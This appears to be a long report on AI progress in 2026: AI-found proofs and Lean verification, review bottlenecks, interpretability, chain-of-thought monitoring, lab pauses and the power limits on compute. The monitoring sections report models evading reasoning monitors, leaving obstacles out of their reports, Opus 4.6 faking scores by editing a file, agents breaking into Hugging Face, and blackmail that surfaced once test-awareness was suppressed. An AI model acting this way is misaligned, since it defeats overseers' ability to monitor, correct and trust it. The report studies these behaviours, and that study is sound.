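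On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the year's most famous result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with Claude. Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It is that all the zeros of the zeta function, except some easy ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2. These zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers spread along the number line.

Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17.4 million lines of Lean, but no human-readable proof. By the next day, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative had certified the statement and the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the two groups used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof.

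Andrew Sutherland of MIT separately confirmed that all 175,187 modules compile and that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The theorems also cover the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist, told The New York Times that he was "98 or 99 percent certain" of the result, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*.

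Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and other Anthropic staff used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, a reduction of 99.6%. They also published a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the cut was difficult because only 6.6% of the original code belonged to the final argument, while the rest built the mathematical tools it needed. Volunteers had tried deleting everything the main theorems didn't use, but this removed at most 8%.

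Sernau's team expanded the definitions into one long argument, simplified it across file boundaries, and repackaged it. In places they replaced the mathematics with a shorter argument. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine. The short version, which checkers also accepted, takes an hour or two on an ordinary computer. The huge line count was thus mostly a product of how Claude had worked, and is little evidence of how deep the theorem is. Alpöge had also said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, but later admitted he was joking, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

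Human understanding of the proof has progressed more slowly. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the core argument in 15 steps, and other projects have produced written versions of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. At the start of December nobody had completed an independent human review, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years, so the listing isn't a sign of doubt about this proof.

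### Did Lean find these proofs or check them?

Most of the evidence suggests that OpenAI used formal verification to check its results rather than to find them. In August the company published ten earlier results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The model first found the solutions, at a cost of roughly $2,000 in tokens, and people then used it to prepare manuscripts. It converted the proofs into Lean only afterwards, according to the announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

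The October release fits the same pattern. More than half of its main results had no Lean proof, so finding those results can't have required a finished formal proof. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

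September's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, took a much larger effort. OpenAI used a swarm of agents and reportedly spent millions of dollars on computing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced related work on fluid equations around the same time. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) says Lean played a major role in both projects, but that doesn't show whether the agents used it to search for an argument or only to confirm one.

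Pachocki credits OpenAI's breakthroughs to a stronger base model, and he doesn't mention Lean in his post. Formal proof could still have contributed a lot at an earlier stage. If OpenAI rewarded the model for checked proofs during training, the model could have learned habits of careful reasoning that it later used in ordinary language. The order of events in August shows how the model found ten proofs, but not how it became able to find them. OpenAI and Anthropic have said little in public about how much of their training uses Lean, so outsiders can't determine how much formal proof contributed.

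For very long proofs, Lean probably does help with the search. The clearest case is Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so the task was to put it into a form a computer could check. According to Anthropic, Claude did this in 11 days, working largely on its own, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each theorem had a 99.99% chance of being right without a checker, errors were independent, and the proof needed every theorem, the chance that the whole proof was correct would be 0.9999²⁹⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 99.9% per theorem, it would be practically zero. With Lean checking the work, Claude could correct each mistake before building on it.

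Something similar may have happened with the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge says he started from a 1969 argument in which Sergei Stepanov proved an analogue of the hypothesis in an easier setting. Stepanov relied on a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a chain of transformations, and that Claude determined how long the chain had to be. He admits that he hasn't mastered the parts Claude supplied and that his description of them "might make zero sense," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He pointed to the Lean code to settle any doubt.

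An earlier Claude result shows how much easier it is to check a result when people can read the proof. A research version of the model failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but raised the share of zeros proven to obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic. Two of the company's mathematicians studied the paper and wrote a concise version for experts. Claude also produced a formal proof, but people could have judged the result without it.

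Without Lean, OpenAI's model would probably still have found most of the August and October proofs, but mathematicians would have had no quick way to sort through hundreds of hard-to-read manuscripts. The problem would have been far worse for the Riemann proof, because 17 million lines from an author who didn't fully understand them would have convinced nobody. The evidence suggests that most of the discoveries came from stronger models and a lot of inference, and that formal verification let people believe the longest proofs within a day. Verification may also have made those longest proofs possible.

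### Proving the wrong thing

If someone left the "+ 1" out of the definition of an odd number above, Lean would still accept a suitable proof that the square of an "odd" number is "odd", although the theorem would be about even numbers. The kernel can't catch this mistake because it doesn't check whether a definition matches what people meant.

In the forum thread *MENTA v6*, González (2025) announced a full Lean formalisation of a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, verified with no gaps. Within minutes, a reviewer pointed to a line that used a placeholder instead of the real definition of the zeta function. Lean had therefore checked a theorem about the placeholder, which establishes nothing about prime numbers.

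Alpöge's proof was much better protected against a misstated theorem. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year before Claude's proof. Reviewers used two comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched the Mathlib statement exactly. The statement is also short enough for number theorists to read and check that it means what it should, even though they can't read the proof.

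Hidden assumptions are another risk. On 29 November, the start-up Axiom Math announced an extension of Alpöge's method to a broader family of zeta functions. Its Lean code compiles but assumes three additional axioms, which Axiom Math declared. Each is meant to stand for a published theorem. Someone still has to check that the axioms match those theorems, because a slightly stronger version could be false, and anything can be proved from a false axiom.

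Software specifications are usually harder to get right than mathematical ones. If the specification for the sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, with the same repetitions. Even then, it doesn't limit how long the program takes or how much memory it uses.

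Most goals have no formal specification. Nobody can define in formal logic what makes a good business plan, a fair contract or a readable explanation of a proof. A developer can formalise a few aspects, such as whether the plan's figures add up, but a model trained only on those aspects may learn to produce bad plans with correct arithmetic.

### What formal proofs cost

High costs long confined formal proof to a few specialists. The usual reference point in software is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues described how they proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C met their specification. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took 20 person-years, of which about 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into tools and methods. At 220 working days a year, that is about half a day of work and 23 lines of proof for each line of code. A company might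 pay for that much work on the software in an aircraft or a pacemaker, but not on a shopping site.

Verification was similarly slow for mathematicians. Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn said in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalising one page of a textbook took several days or even weeks, even when Lean already had all the necessary concepts. Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked the formalisation community in 2020 to check one of his proofs and waited half a year for confirmation.

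AI has greatly reduced the effort of formal verification, at least in mathematics. In 2024, a team of mathematicians began to formalise Maryna Viazovska's proof of the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. After they had made a detailed plan and translated part of the proof, an AI system called Gauss helped them finish in five days, according to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*.

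Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days for its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, or almost 1.2 million a day, while the seL4 team averaged about 45 lines of proof per person per day. Much of Claude's code may be as bloated as the first version of the Riemann proof, which would make this comparison too favorable to Claude. If the Fermat proof could shrink by the same factor of about 230, it would be about 57,000 lines long, or roughly 5,000 lines per day of work. That is still more than 100 times the seL4 rate per person, though it leaves out the cost of computing.

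That factor doesn't apply directly to software. Fermat's Last Theorem has a one-line statement and a known proof, whereas seL4 needed a specification of how an entire operating system core should behave. Programs, unlike theorems, also change, and a new feature can break a proof that took months to write. AI should help with the repairs too, and developers are building tools for this. In 2025 the Lean community announced CSLib, a library of formal computer science, and Velvet, a verifier for ordinary step-by-step programs, was released. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof are themselves verified software.

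If AI keeps reducing the work needed to prove programs correct, writing the specification will become the larger part of the work. The first programs to benefit will probably be those whose purpose is easy to state exactly. A compression program, for instance, must return the original file when it unpacks a compressed one. Accounting software is harder to specify because it has to follow tax rules that people wrote in ordinary language and still argue about.

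### Tasks that a model can't rehearse

Even a perfect check is of limited use in training if the model can't practice the task, which is the premise of Patel's case for continual learning. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he argues that a task must be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point. Theorem-proving is verifiable, and it is also grindable because a thousand copies of a model can work on the same theorem without interfering with each other.

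The identical start matters because reinforcement learning compares attempts with one another. If 16 attempts at the same problem end differently, the cause must be something the model did, apart from a little randomness in the environment. But when sales agents each visit a different customer, some will succeed because their customer was already keen to buy, and training will reinforce whatever those agents happened to say.

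Patel's test case is computer use, meaning the operation of ordinary websites and applications. Success is easy to verify, for example by checking whether an item is in the shopping basket, yet models have improved more slowly here than in coding and mathematics. A developer can let a thousand agents work on separate copies of a software project, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through the same checkout. Developers therefore build imitations of popular sites and applications, which takes a lot of labour. Patel expects rapid progress once models can build accurate imitations themselves.

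Computer use is an imperfect test of Patel's explanation. He also mentions that models see far less good visual data than text in pretraining, and that video fills the context window quickly. Either problem could slow progress even if the practice environments were perfect imitations. His explanation would look much stronger if models caught up soon after developers got better practice environments, without a major change in pretraining.

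His argument is stronger for tasks that no one can imitate, such as building a business. A better grader wouldn't make it practical to run many attempts at such a task. If one attempt takes three months to show results, 1,000 attempts in a row would take 250 years. Running them side by side would need 1,000 comparable businesses, and the agents might compete for the same customers.

### Review as the bottleneck

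In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Mathematicians already had too little time for such review before AI. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in which mathematicians, unable to check every result they build on, tend to rely on authors and journals they know. A Lean proof lets them rely on a stranger's result as well.

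Even when a proof comes with a Lean version, experts still need time to understand it. OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation, with a Lean version. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz then spent essentially all her time for several weeks figuring out how the proof worked, with colleagues including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture. Her husband, Scott Aaronson, describes this in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026). When an AI system proved a conjecture named after him, he believed the proof before he understood it, because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had read and understood the argument.

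Programmers have a similar problem, but their checker is a colleague, who is less reliable. To change shared code, a developer submits a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague usually has to approve. A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found 2.09 times as many pull requests with AI assistance. If total review time stayed the same, each request would get less than half as much of it as before. A team can accept shorter reviews, let the queue grow, or move people from writing code to reviewing it.

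Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. One would expect this gap if something other than writing code limits the pace of releases.

A simple model gives a rough idea of how tight that limit is. Assume that each release requires some coding followed by other work, and that AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast without affecting the rest. If s is the share of time that coding took originally, then

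speed-up in releases = 1 / (1 − s + s/2.8)

For releases to rise by 30%, s has to be about 36%. The other 64% would then cap the gain at about 56%, however fast the coding became. These numbers are only illustrative, because the 180% is the top of the measured range and more activity doesn't always mean faster work. Some of the extra code may have been worthless. The other 64% also includes testing, planning and deciding what customers want, as well as review.

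Still, the model shows why a software company might care more about checking than about a better coding model. If a stronger coding model doubled coding speed again, to 5.6 times the original, the release rate would rise from 1.3 to about 1.4 times the original. Halving the time spent on everything else instead would raise it to about 2.2 times.

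## Interpretability and whether progress waits for it

Interpretability researchers study the calculations that produce a model's work, while proof checkers, test suites and reviewers judge the finished result. In an April 2025 passage reproduced by the blogger Manton Reece (2025), Amodei wrote that developers don't understand how their own models work and that the goal of interpretability is something like a highly precise MRI scan of a model.

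A better understanding of how models work could affect progress in two ways. It could make models more capable by helping developers choose data, find faults or train more effectively. It could also become a condition for further progress, if developers and governments refuse to go past a certain point without it. These two claims need largely separate evidence.

### Reading a model's internal states

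While a network processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Every layer reads this list and adds to it, and the final version determines the next token. Researchers can record all the numbers at any point, which they call activations, but the hard part is working out what they mean.

The simplest tool is a probe. To build one that detects Spanish, a researcher records activations on many Spanish texts and many other texts, averages each set, and subtracts the second average from the first. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the difference is the direction (2, 0). The researcher scores a new activation by multiplying it by this direction, entry by entry, and adding the results. An activation of (2.5, 4) scores 5, which suggests Spanish, while (1, 4) scores 2. A high score suggests that the information is present, but the model may not use it. The probe may also have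 picked up something that accompanies Spanish, such as accented letters.

A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. Networks also seem to represent more concepts than there are numbers in an activation, so the directions for different concepts overlap. Researchers therefore build a large dictionary of directions, called sparse features, and describe each activation with as few of them as possible. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) could be three units of the first plus four of the second, or five units of the third. Researchers choose the single direction because they assume that only a few concepts are active at once.

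A circuit is the chain of steps that leads from input to output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The values 21, 42 and 49 became prominent at successively later layers. The team then edited the activations and found that each value affected the answer at about the layer where it had become prominent.

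Researchers test a reading by making such edits, called interventions. They can delete a direction, add more of it, or swap it for another. If the output doesn't change as expected, the reading is probably wrong or the model isn't using that information.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues looked for activations that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations there would change the final layer's activations, and averaged the result over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

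J = average of ∂(final activation) / ∂(activation at this layer)

J is a matrix of derivatives, known as a Jacobian, which gives the Jacobian lens its name. Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the network's usual last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The averaging separates a general tendency to produce a word from its use in a particular prompt.

One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranked highly in the lens at the middle layers. The team then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation:

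new activation = old activation + (a − s) × spider direction + (s − a) × ant direction

Here s and a are the original amounts of "spider" and "ant". If s is 5 and a is 1, the edit removes four units of "spider", adds four of "ant", and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. After the swap, the model's answer changed to 6.

On 50 questions with a similar hidden step, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the hidden concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model used the concept before it had worked out the answer, and that the swap didn't work simply because the "spider" direction contains some "8".

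The team also built ordinary probes for hidden concepts and split each probe into two parts. One part, in what they call the J-space, was a combination of up to 25 of the lens's word directions. It accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest of the probe changed the answer on 28%, and on only 6% when the team stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

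The lens is still far from Amodei's MRI. It covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. One kind of swap, which the team tried on 16 types of question, worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the team doubled its strength. Much of the model's processing bypasses the J-space. For example, after the team replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

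Researchers outside Anthropic have begun to check the work. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on another open model.

### Does insight make models more capable?

Gurnee and colleagues used their findings to design a training method. They trained a model only on the answers it would give if interrupted during a task and asked to reflect, never on its behaviour in the task itself. The model then behaved dishonestly less often on Anthropic's tests. Representations of words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the J-space during those tasks, and deleting them undid most of the improvement.

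Anthropic doesn't report the size of the improvement in its summary, and a model that behaves more honestly isn't necessarily more capable. The method could also make the lens less useful for audits, because an auditor learns less from finding "honest" in a model's J-space if the developer trained the model so that the word would appear there.

In Jiajun Fan's experiment, a model solved about 32 more of 490 mathematics problems after weakening one of its own internal directions. But ordinary debugging can improve capability as much. A change in numerical precision helped Khatri and colleagues' model, and making that change required no knowledge of what the model represented.

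Larger gains are plausible. Anthropic reports that when Claude read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out, "ERROR" appeared in its J-space. If models often register faults internally without mentioning them, developers could train them to report those faults and get better work from the same base model. The size of the gain would depend on how often this happens, and we can't tell that from one example.

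Deleting the J-space contents reduced multi-step reasoning to almost nothing. This shows that the model needs those contents for such reasoning, but not that developers could improve the reasoning by reading them. Two small results are too few to estimate how much interpretability could add to capability, but they give little reason to expect it to add as much as pretraining or reinforcement learning soon.

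### Reading what the model writes

An easier way for developers to monitor a model is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. A second model can scan this reasoning for signs that the first intends to misbehave. In July 2025, Pachocki and researchers from several rival companies called the method promising but imperfect in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It works only as long as models write down the reasoning that drives their behavior.

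OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra was harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include anything incriminating. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and the company found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. It still took the trend seriously and called for audits that go beyond written reasoning.

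OpenAI released Astra the same day, arguing that the model behaved better even though its reasoning revealed less. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also extended monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involved tools, which it said took significant compute. The release counts against the view that progress stops when developers lose insight into their models.

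### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

OpenAI did stop or delay work at least four times in 2026:

| When | What OpenAI stopped or held back | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| By July | Access to an internal model that works alone for long periods | New behavioural tests, stronger safeguards and limited access |
| August | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run | Tighter monitoring, alignment and security |
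| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Training without internet access |
| Late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later |

OpenAI's pause in August is the best evidence that progress can wait for assurance. It came after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face and early signs emerged that Astra had reached OpenAI's critical level of cyber capability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls it the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until it had more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

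Smaller pauses are now routine. If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence that progress waits for interpretability, because OpenAI's complaints were about behaviour that testers can see without looking inside the network. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

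Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which sounds similar to one of the complaints about GPT-6.1. OpenAI still released it, making it the second release in a row to go ahead even though monitoring had become harder.

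The September pause began after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI tightened its security and resumed training offline. It called this the responsible approach given "the current state of alignment research, monitoring systems, and the security of internet infrastructure", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. Limited insight changed how OpenAI trained but did not end the training.

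In this case, containment served as an imperfect substitute for understanding, because the barriers themselves may have faults. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

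The direct slowdown was modest. The August and September training pauses lasted 25 days in total, about 7% of a year, and the August one stopped only part of the work. Monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, according to Help Net Security. A developer whose compute grows four- to fivefold a year makes up a 20% overhead in six or seven weeks. Delays to the largest run and to GPT-6.1 may have slowed progress more, but still by far less than the 40–60% of yearly progress that a freeze on the size of training runs might remove. One company also made these decisions voluntarily and could reverse them as soon as it was satisfied.

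### Are behavioural tests enough?

If behavioural tests can establish that a model is safe to release, developers don't need to wait for interpretability. OpenAI's experience with the long-running internal model partly supports this. OpenAI first allowed limited, monitored use of the model, saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed, and built new tests from those failures before restoring access. "Pre-deployment evaluations remain essential, but deployment reveals behaviors they miss," the company told IT Brief New Zealand. That approach works for faults that show up early and do little damage, but it doesn't protect against a catastrophic first failure.

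Detecting rare failures also takes very many tests. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. A perfect record on 54,000 tasks would still be compatible with a failure rate of one in 18,000, or about 56,000 failures in a billion tasks. Astra's record in the coding simulation wasn't perfect, so its real failure rate could be higher.

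The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may be false. In an Anthropic test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and found material it could use to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never resorted to blackmail, but words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space as it read the emails. When researchers suppressed these representations, it sometimes threatened blackmail.

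This result shows that a perfect score can depend partly on the model recognising a test. It doesn't prove that Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail a real executive, because the edit could have distorted the model in other ways. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, so the problem persists. Six days after release, OpenAI added a caveat to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), noting that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

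Behavioural tests were enough for OpenAI to go ahead with its releases in 2026. The case for interpretability is much stronger when the question is whether those tests justified the releases.

### Amodei's race

Amodei argued that because developers grow a model's abilities through training instead of programming them one by one, training could also produce a tendency to deceive people or seek power. He acknowledged in April 2025 that nobody had solid evidence of this in truly real-world settings, but said such behavior would be hard to detect without being able to see the model's internal reasoning. He wanted Anthropic to be able to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, according to Ben's Bites' *Anthropic CEO wants to open the black box of AI models*.

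Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* argues for understanding AI models, but it doesn't predict that progress will wait for that understanding. Amodei calls technological progress inexorable and writes, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He thought interpretability was urgent because more powerful models would arrive whether or not anyone understood them. Critics of the claim that progress depends on interpretability cite the long record of capability rising without much understanding, which is one of Amodei's own premises.

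He has since changed his mind, at least about the pace of AI development. In late 2026 he published two essays under the title "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Mowshowitz, the second sets out what AI legislation should include and describes steps Anthropic has taken on its own.

Interpretability has also become more useful since 2025. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model faked an improvement by editing a file of scores, and the word "manipulation" appeared in its J-space as it typed the false values. Auditors could have caught the false numbers by checking the file, but the J-space reading gave them evidence that the edit was deliberate.

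Interpretability may still fall behind as models grow. In the lens results, swaps worked at least as often in Sonnet and Opus as in the smaller Haiku, which is slightly reassuring, but all three models belong to one generation. Anthropic says the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of a model's internal activity, and the lens can't explain the rest. Amodei's goal of reliable detection looks ambitious with 2027 a month away.

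### Pachocki's proposed limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree to wait. In Pachocki (2026), *An Alien Mind*, published three days after Astra's release, he described his alarm at the prospect of machines smarter than people. According to *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, he warns that alignment techniques are inadequate and monitoring is starting to fail, and calls for a combination of slowdowns, coordination and AI systems that do alignment research.

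His later post on log-perplexity turns this into a proposal that OpenAI and its rivals agree on a first limit, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and on a concrete achievement that would allow them to pass it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Further limits would follow. He expects current auditing methods to deteriorate further as models improve. He thinks AI should speed up work on alignment and monitoring, but probably not enough to keep up with the pretraining advances it could make possible as soon as 2027.

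If developers agreed to such limits, progress would have to wait for understanding. In comments collected by Zvi, Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and hoped the field would agree on common limits. METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural measure for such limits. Another METR employee thought a perplexity limit would be better than a limit on compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

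The choice of measurement would determine how much progress had to wait. If OpenAI keeps up its 2026 pace, a limit at a log-perplexity of 0.70 could take effect in 2027. But developers could stay within that limit and keep improving reinforcement learning and reasoning, as OpenAI did between GPT-4o and o3. The "other measurements" would have to cover those methods too.

Someone would also have to decide when developers had reached the milestone. A company with a model ready to release has a strong incentive to declare its new monitor good enough, so someone outside the company would need to make that judgment. A company that waited alone would fall behind its rivals, which is why Pachocki told reporters in August that laboratories and countries needed tools for coordinating the pace. Altman suggests starting with the White House Accord, under which companies agreed to establish safety standards,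 but the accord is voluntary.

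## Electric power as a limit on compute

Unlike the limits that Pachocki proposes, a shortage of electricity would slow AI without companies' agreement. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, has said that every future data centre will be "power-limited", and Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). Both companies would gain from faster approval of power lines and power stations.

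### From watts to a training run

Watts measure how fast something uses energy, and watt-hours measure how much it has used. A 1,000-watt heater that runs for three hours uses 3,000 watt-hours, or 3 kilowatt-hours. Large data centres need megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (billions). A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (trillions of watt-hours).

A grid connection is a physical link to the electricity network plus the operator's permission to draw power through it, up to a set maximum. A region can have plenty of power stations and still be unable to supply a new data centre, because the lines and transformers in between would overload on days of peak demand.

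The amount of training a gigawatt can support can be estimated from a 100-day run (8.64 million seconds) at a hypothetical site with 1 gigawatt for its computing hardware. Each accelerator, the kind of chip that does AI arithmetic, needs 1.7 kilowatts, including its share of the networking and other equipment. Nvidia rates its GB200 generation at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per accelerator at 16-bit precision, and each accelerator is assumed to reach 40% of that in practice.

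- accelerators = 1,000,000 kW / 1.7 kW ≈ 590,000
- training compute = 590,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Power per chip is the least certain input. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 mostly older chips, at about 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Estimates by the research firm Bernstein, reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), are $35 billion per gigawatt and $5.9 million per rack. These imply about 5,900 racks of 72 chips per gigawatt, or 2.3 kilowatts per chip. Using this higher figure would cut the result to 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The other two inputs, utilisation and training time, are typical of past training runs. Meta reported 38 to 43% utilisation for its largest Llama 3 model, and GPT-4 reportedly took 90 to 100 days to train.

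The largest published estimate for a training run is about a tenth of this. *Power & grid demand*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The site in the example could complete that run in ten days, and could train most of the Claude models of 2026 in two days or less.

At least one site of this size already exists. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle campus had 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware in November, followed by xAI's Colossus 2 with 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site with 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. So the power available at a single site probably isn't what has kept the known training runs at or below 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

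The companies haven't disclosed the compute behind their latest flagship models, and one of those training runs may have been much larger. They also use the same chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and customers' queries. A power shortage would more likely limit total compute than the size of a single training run.

### Cheap electricity, expensive delays

Epoch AI has modelled the yearly cost of a typical American site with 1 gigawatt of computing hardware. It assumes that the hardware runs at 71% of capacity on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14%, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour:

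1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million

For the capital cost, Epoch AI estimates $30 billion for the computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Its cost model charges about 24% of the price of servers and 13% of the price of buildings to each year, to cover both wear and the cost of the money. That makes $7.2 billion plus $1.8 billion, or $9 billion a year, about 15 times the electricity bill. (The newer cost model puts the total for everything at $8.5 billion, of which electricity is 7%.)

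If the price of electricity doubled, the site's yearly costs would therefore rise by only 6 or 7%. But if the finished site had to wait a year for its connection, $9 billion of capital would be idle. A developer would normally reduce that loss by delaying the chip purchase, but it would still lose whatever the chips would have earned. Either way, it makes sense to pay several times the usual price for power that arrives a year earlier.

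A developer can also afford its own power station. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* cites an estimate of $3.5 billion for a gas plant that could power a 1-gigawatt data centre, compared with roughly $30 billion for the centre and its chips. The difficulty is getting the turbines and permits in time.

### How much power AI uses

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025). The agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that their use rose 17% in 2025, to about 485 terawatt-hours, while world electricity demand grew 3%. Electricity use by AI-focused centres grew 50%.

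In November 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, with AI-focused centres accounting for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That is about 3% of world demand, so AI would still use a small share of the world's electricity. The projection implies growth of about 16% a year, slightly slower than in 2025. The IEA says equipment shortages moderate its outlook, so the projection doesn't measure how much power AI companies want.

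The 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 correspond to an average draw of 55 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* puts the world's data-centre capacity at 120 gigawatts, with another 120 due by the end of the decade. Much of this capacity is idle or partly used at any moment, but the grid must be able to supply peak demand.

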